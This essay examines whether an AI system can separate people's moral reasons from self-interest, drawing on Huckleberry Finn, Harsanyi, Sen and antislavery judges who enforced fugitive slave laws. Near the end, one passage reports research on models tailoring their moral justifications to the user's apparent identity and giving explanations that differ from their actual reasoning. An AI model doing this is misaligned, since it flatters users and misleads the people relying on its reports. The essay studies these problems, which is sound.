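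People also answer questions for mixed reasons, so researchers have to study answers the same way they study gifts. They can ask some people anonymously and others in front of an audience, or ask people before and after they learn what they stand to gain. The differences between these answers show roughly how large e is and in which direction it points. But they won't show errors that everyone makes in every version, such as a prejudice the whole town shares.

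Stated judgments are better evidence when people fail to live up to their own standards, as with the passengers who approved of cars they would not buy. They are most useful from people who understand the facts, have nothing to gain, answer in private, and know whether they are judging a person, a machine or a rule. Choices are better evidence of how much someone will give up for a principle, and of how they respond to a situation they find hard to imagine, as with the mice. Neither helps much in a dispute where everyone asked has a side and every choice benefits the person making it.

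Combining stated judgments with choices helps most when they disagree. Before any collector has called, an assistant could ask the householder what she thinks she owes to charities that come to the door. If she says she owes them nothing and then gives twenty euros the following week, the assistant shouldn't automatically treat either as her real view. It could ask her about the difference. She might say that she felt trapped, or that the collector had told her something about the hospital that changed her mind. She could be making excuses, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what she will do when the hospital's envelope arrives.

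## Does picking out the moral reasons require a moral standpoint?

If the householder says she gave because she felt trapped, her assistant can conclude that conscience had little to do with her decision, without having its own opinion about whether she ought to have given. This seems to contradict Davis's premise that a machine can't tell which reasons are moral unless it makes moral judgments itself. Whether there is a real contradiction depends on what the assistant is trying to find out.

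### What people think is right, and what is right

Finding out what a person thinks is right is a different task from finding out what is right. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz noted that a meat-eater can tell a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The meat-eater applies the friend's standard correctly without sharing it.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, does the same with a much worse moral standard. Heinrich Himmler ran the Nazi concentration camps and organised the murder of millions. In a speech to SS generals, he described the killing as a hard duty and praised men who had done it and remained "decent fellows". He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to inner conflict. Bennett calls Himmler's principles "a sick, bad, wicked morality", but still a morality, because Himmler sincerely accepted them and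 struggled to live up to them. Bennett could therefore identify Himmler's moral reasons while completely rejecting them.

The premise is therefore false if it means that an observer must approve of the moral reasons he identifies. It is true of working out what is right, which requires making a moral judgment. Predicting people's moral judgments requires only identifying their moral reasons, so the premise is a weaker objection to prediction than it seems.

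But Bennett had a morality of his own, which may have helped him recognise someone else's. A machine without a morality would need a test for telling moral reasons from other reasons that it could apply without approving of the reasons that pass.

### Asking the person

The simplest test is to count a reason as moral if the person treats it as one. The best evidence for this test is that ordinary people keep moral questions apart from questions of advantage. Zhou (2026), in *Is It Good to be Good?*, asked 111 people, the youngest aged 11, about imaginary characters who had to choose between morality and self-interest. Some characters could act against their own interests to help a person or intervene on someone's behalf. Others could gain by stealing or taking a bribe. Participants said what the character should do, whether it was permissible to put self-interest first, and whether acting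 morally would be good for the character. They overwhelmingly condemned stealing and bribery, even when they thought the character would be better off for it.

These participants had nothing to gain, but people who do may sincerely call a reason moral when they have chosen it out of self-interest. The people who favoured whichever rule of fair pay suited their imagined role would probably have said they were just being fair, and an observer who took them at their word would have recorded a self-interested choice as a moral one.

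### Taking everyone's place

Testing for impartiality can reveal self-interest that a person hasn't noticed. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, argues that everyone has both personal and moral preferences, which he had earlier called subjective and ethical. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences give everybody's interests the same weight, but they may have little influence on what a person does. They guide his thinking in the "possibly very rare" moments when he makes himself take an impartial view. If Harsanyi is right, a record of everyday choices mostly reflects personal preferences rather than moral ones.

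His example is a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich. This is a personal preference. It would be a moral one if he still preferred capitalism on the assumption that he had an equal chance of ending up in any position in society. Harsanyi shows that a rational person who made this assumption would choose the system with the highest average well-being:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

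Here n is the number of people, U₁ is the well-being of the person in the first position, and W is the score that the impartial person gives the system.

Harsanyi traces the idea to Adam Smith's impartial spectator and to Kant's demand that moral rules apply to everyone, and Rawls later arrived independently at the similar veil of ignorance. The idea also has some experimental support, since students who read the motorcycle case before learning which side they were on disagreed less about a fair settlement.

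But Harsanyi and Rawls drew different conclusions from nearly the same thought experiment. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would choose the system that is best for whoever ends up worst off, a rule that Harsanyi considered highly irrational. Suppose a society of three people is choosing between two tax systems:

| | Best-off person | Middle person | Worst-off person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
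| System A | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| System B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Harsanyi's rule favours A and Rawls's favours B. If the best-off person votes for B, she gives up 4 units, and an observer who follows Rawls will attribute her vote to moral conviction. An observer who follows Harsanyi will see that it matches neither her own interests nor the impartial choice, and may consider it a mistake. So the observer must either choose a theory of justice before sorting her motives or count any sincere attempt at impartiality as moral, whatever conclusion it leads to.

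Even the looser version fails for Himmler. He told his generals that he cared whether other nations starved only so far as Germany needed them as slaves. This view is not at all impartial, so by Harsanyi's definition it isn't a moral judgment. That is the wrong result if we want to know what Himmler thought was right.

Less extreme moralities have the same problem. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Mbuti of central Africa think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. Harsanyi can accommodate some kinds of partiality, because he applies his test to general rules rather than single acts, and a person with an equal chance of being anyone might well choose a society where parents put their own children first. The Mbuti rule is harder to accommodate unless outsiders are left out of the n people his formula averages over, and somebody has to decide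 who those people are.

### Asking whether permission would change it

Psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel separate morality from convention by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Young children typically say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it, but that talking out of turn would be fine with permission. An observer can ask this question without having any view about hitting. Asking it would have helped with Delphi's labels, which did not distinguish rudeness from cruelty. Nichols lists the distinction between morality and convention among the features of moral thinking that a theory of moral learning has to explain, though the entry also discusses whether to reject it.

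Moral reasons are hard to separate from conventional ones because people can think it morally right to follow a rule just because it is the rule. British drivers know that driving on the left is a convention that Parliament could change, but they also think it would be very wrong to drive on the right while that convention is in force. The convention determines which side they drive on, but following it matters to them because they don't want to kill anyone. An observer who asked only whether driving on the right would be acceptable if Parliament allowed it would miss this moral reason and classify the whole judgment as conventional.

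### The judges who returned fugitives

This difficulty is greatest when the rule itself is unjust. Before the American Civil War, the Constitution and the Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850 required the return of people who had escaped from slavery into free states. In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Cover studied judges who opposed slavery but enforced these laws anyway. A review in VQR quotes his conclusion that judges facing this conflict "almost uniformly applied the legal rules".

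*Justice Accused at 45* (Levinson and Graber, 2022) quotes the judges. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, said in 1822 that the slave trade violated "all the maxims of justice, mercy and humanity". Twenty years later he wrote the Court's opinion upholding the 1793 Act, and told a friend, "I take my standard of duty as a judge from the Constitution." His colleague John McLean, who also condemned slavery, wrote that judges "look to the law and to the law only".

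A system that learned from the rulings of judges who hated slavery but returned fugitives to it would conclude that the judges approved of slavery. A system that first removed the influence of the law, on the theory that law isn't morality, would recover their hatred of slavery but would still get their moral judgment wrong, because they thought they ought to return the fugitives. They learned what the law required by reading the statute, but they followed it because of a separate conviction about a judge's duty. Ely (1975), in *Review of “Justice Accused”*, lists the four justifications that Cover found: an ordered society depended on respect for the Constitution's limits, other branches of government had control over slavery, the survival of the Union was at stake, and the judges had sworn an oath. Most people would count keeping an oath and preventing the break-up of one's country as moral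 reasons, even if they were bad reasons for sending someone back to slavery.

Bunk's *Justice / Argument* quotes a judge, apparently Joseph Swan of Ohio, who imagined himself as the prisoner before his own court and hoped he would have the "moral courage" to send himself back to jail. He called his reason moral, and he was willing to apply it to himself. Yet the duty would have disappeared if Congress had repealed the Act, so by the test of permission it was only a convention. Swan's case was about people who had rescued a fugitive, and he might have found impartiality harder if he had imagined being the fugitive instead.

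The judges may have had less admirable motives too. Ely points out that McLean wanted to be president, and that Story privately suggested appointing federal commissioners to help enforce the fugitive slave laws, which makes his opposition to slavery look lukewarm. Self-interest doesn't explain Swan's ruling well, since it lost him renomination in 1859. Some abolitionists argued that a judge with a conscience should resign, which would have let him keep his oath without sending anyone back to slavery. The idea won no support among judges, so loyalty to the oath was probably not their only reason for staying on the bench.

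Cover also thought the law was clear. *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* (2011) argues that it was not, and that neutral legal principles would have supported a ruling either for or against the 1850 Act. On this account, prominent antislavery judges upheld the Act partly because they believed the Union depended on it.

An observer can investigate much of what motivated a decision without taking a moral position. As Levinson and Graber note, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 paid commissioners $10 for returning an alleged fugitive and $5 for finding in the fugitive's favour, which might have given them a financial motive to order the return. It is harder to say whether wanting to save the Union was a moral reason, a patriotic one or a political one. Archival work can't settle that, because the answer depends on what one thinks morality includes.

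### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Unlike the judges, who did what they thought was right, Huckleberry Finn does what he thinks is wrong in Mark Twain's novel. Huck is a white boy from Missouri travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they get close to free territory, Huck's conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner, who never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim ever had, and Huck's resolve weakens. When two slave hunters ask about the man on the raft, Huck says the man is white. He goes back feeling that he has done wrong.

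Bennett observes that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck thinks about property, gratitude and what Jim's owner has done to deserve losing him. Against these he has only a feeling for Jim, which he regards as weakness.

An AI system that perfectly separated Huck's moral judgment from his other motives would learn to hand Jim over, whereas a cruder system that copied his actions would learn to lie to slave hunters. Huck's moral judgment is the worst thing to learn from him, even though most of the worry about mixed motives is that fear and vanity will distort the moral part. Considering what sort of person Huck wishes he were, as Yudkowsky proposes, wouldn't help, because Huck wishes he were strong enough to turn Jim in. Yudkowsky's proposal would have to rely on what Huck would want if he knew more.

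The philosopher Nomy Arpaly reads the scene differently. She thinks Huck helps Jim because he has come to see Jim as a person, although he has never put this into words, even to himself (Clarke 2020, *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*). On her reading, Huck acts for a good moral reason that he mistakes for weakness. This example supports Davis better than any of his own. "Huck's moral reasons" could mean the reasons Huck considers moral, which an observer can find by listening to him. It could also mean the reasons that really do count morally in favour of what he did, and to find those, the observer has to know that Jim is a person whom nobody can own.

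Telling the system to follow sympathy instead would be too simple. Bennett gives the example of a mother whose sick child screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Out of sympathy, she wants to keep holding him, but she should hand him over. Clarke adds that Huck's sympathy is unreliable because slavery has shaped it. Huck feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children but not for the children. Later in the book, Huck shows no concern when he and Tom Sawyer leave Jim locked up for three weeks as a game, hide metal in his food that damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats.

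Bennett advises keeping one's principles but revising them when sympathy shows what they lead to, without letting sympathy win every time. Huck never considers this and decides to give up on morality and do "whichever come handiest at the time". Clarke puts more weight on deliberate moral thinking, and notes that Huck already disapproves of selling slaves in a way that splits up families. Huck could have reasoned from that disapproval, since Jim ran away when he heard that his owner planned to sell him down the river, far from his wife and children. An assistant could point out that conflict to Huck using only principles he already held. This might not change his mind about slavery, but it would be a way to question his moral judgment without simply overruling it.

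### Commitment

Sen gave another reason why records of choices represent moral motives badly in "Rational Fools", where he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If someone acts to stop torture because hearing about it makes her feel ill, she acts from sympathy, and her own well-being improves when the torture stops. If she feels no worse but acts because she thinks torture is wrong, she acts from commitment. In the clearest cases, a committed person chooses something that she expects to leave her worse off than another option would.

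Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. The first says the small one, of course, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. This reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one. But he is annoyed because he would have taken it out of politeness, while still wanting the large one.

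Revealed preference theory can't represent this difference, since either way it counts him as preferring the small apple. The mistake matters more with the judges. Suppose returning a fugitive makes a judge 5 units worse off, because he hates slavery, and his oath gives him 6 units of reason to return her. He returns her, and a learner infers that he values her return 1 unit more than her release. If Congress then repeals the Act, the learner will predict that he keeps returning people, but he now has 5 units of reason to let them go. Even this example may make the method look better than it is, because someone who thinks an oath settles the matter isn't weighing it against his feelings.

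Sen suggested describing morality as a ranking of preference orderings. A person can have one ordering that reflects his interests and another that he acts on, and can think a third would be better. This captures a lot that a single ordering leaves out, including the smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. But it requires people to say how they rank their own motives, and Huck would rank the slave-catcher's motives highest.

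Commitment is easiest to see when it goes against a person's interests, but often it doesn't. Most of Zhou's participants, especially the children, thought that acting morally was good for oneself, citing emotional, psychological and social benefits. If the householder believes both that giving will make her happier and that she ought to give, her gift fits both motives. Sen allowed for this by counting an act as commitment if the person would still have done it in some circumstances where it no longer served her interests. He admitted that even she may not know whether she would have.

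Raising the stakes ought to make the two motives easier to tell apart. When Zhou's characters had a lot to lose or gain, most participants no longer thought that the moral choice was good for the character. But in the situations about helping and intervening, participants who thought that a moral act would be bad for the character also tended to say that the character was permitted to refuse, and should. The personal sacrifice apparently affected their view of what morality required. So if the householder stops giving when the hospital asks for €500, she may be acting on a conviction that nobody has to give that much, rather than on self-interest. In the situations about stealing and bribery, the sacrifice made no such difference, so an observer who wants to compare the strength of someone's conscience and self-interest might do better to study the wrongs she refuses to commit than what she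 gives.

### If machines can judge for themselves

The circle in Davis's argument is a problem only for a machine that lacks moral judgment. People now rate the moral reasoning of language models highly, according to several studies summarised in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). In one, by Aharoni and colleagues in 2024, people found GPT-4's moral evaluations more rational, trustworthy and intelligent than human ones, although they could tell which were GPT-4's by their lack of emotion. In another, by Dillion and colleagues in 2025, participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of a representative sample of Americans, and also above that of an expert ethicist. Models have improved a great deal since these studies.

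High ratings show that people find the reasoning good, not that it is right. A well-written argument for handing Jim over would probably have scored well in Missouri in the 1840s. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the user's apparent identity, and on gaps between the principles models endorse and their judgments of particular cases. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models appealed mostly to duties while working out an answer and mostly to consequences when explaining it afterwards. A judge's written opinion can similarly differ from her actual reasons.

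A later model without these faults could pick out the moral reasons in a thousand sentencing decisions as well as a thoughtful lawyer could. It would have to make moral judgments to do so, as Davis says, but it would be able to make them. However, prediction was attractive because the standard would come from people's judgments, not from the model. If the model uses its own standard, somebody has to decide whether that standard is right. They could compare its verdicts with people's moral judgments, but they would first have to separate those judgments from people's other motives, which is the job they wanted the model to do.

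### What Davis could say

Davis could give up the claim that recognising a moral reason always takes moral judgment, and argue instead from the cases where the tests disagree. Nobody needs a moral outlook to rule out the influence of a defendant's haircut, which judges themselves wouldn't defend. But the judge's oath, the Mbuti rule about outsiders and Huck's feeling for Jim are much harder to classify. Choosing a test means deciding whether the law can create moral duties, whose interests matter, and whether a person can act morally without knowing it. These are moral questions, or very close to them. And if moral judgments are as local as Davis thinks, nobody can answer these questions once for every case.

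A critic could answer that people can make these choices and write them down, like the other normative assumptions that engineers already need. The machine could also refer a case to people whenever the tests disagree. That would probably work for most of the sorting, but it also gives Davis much of what he wants, since people would still make the hardest judgments.

Davis raises another objection in a footnote to *Law Without Mind*. People might refuse to let AI systems be judges, however good their decisions, for much the same reason that they would refuse them a vote. He notes elsewhere in the article that people who disagree about morality rely partly on elections, and on judges whom they or their representatives choose. This is a serious objection to a machine that sentences people, but it has much less force against an assistant that tells a householder which of her reasons sound moral,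 since she can tell it that it's wrong.
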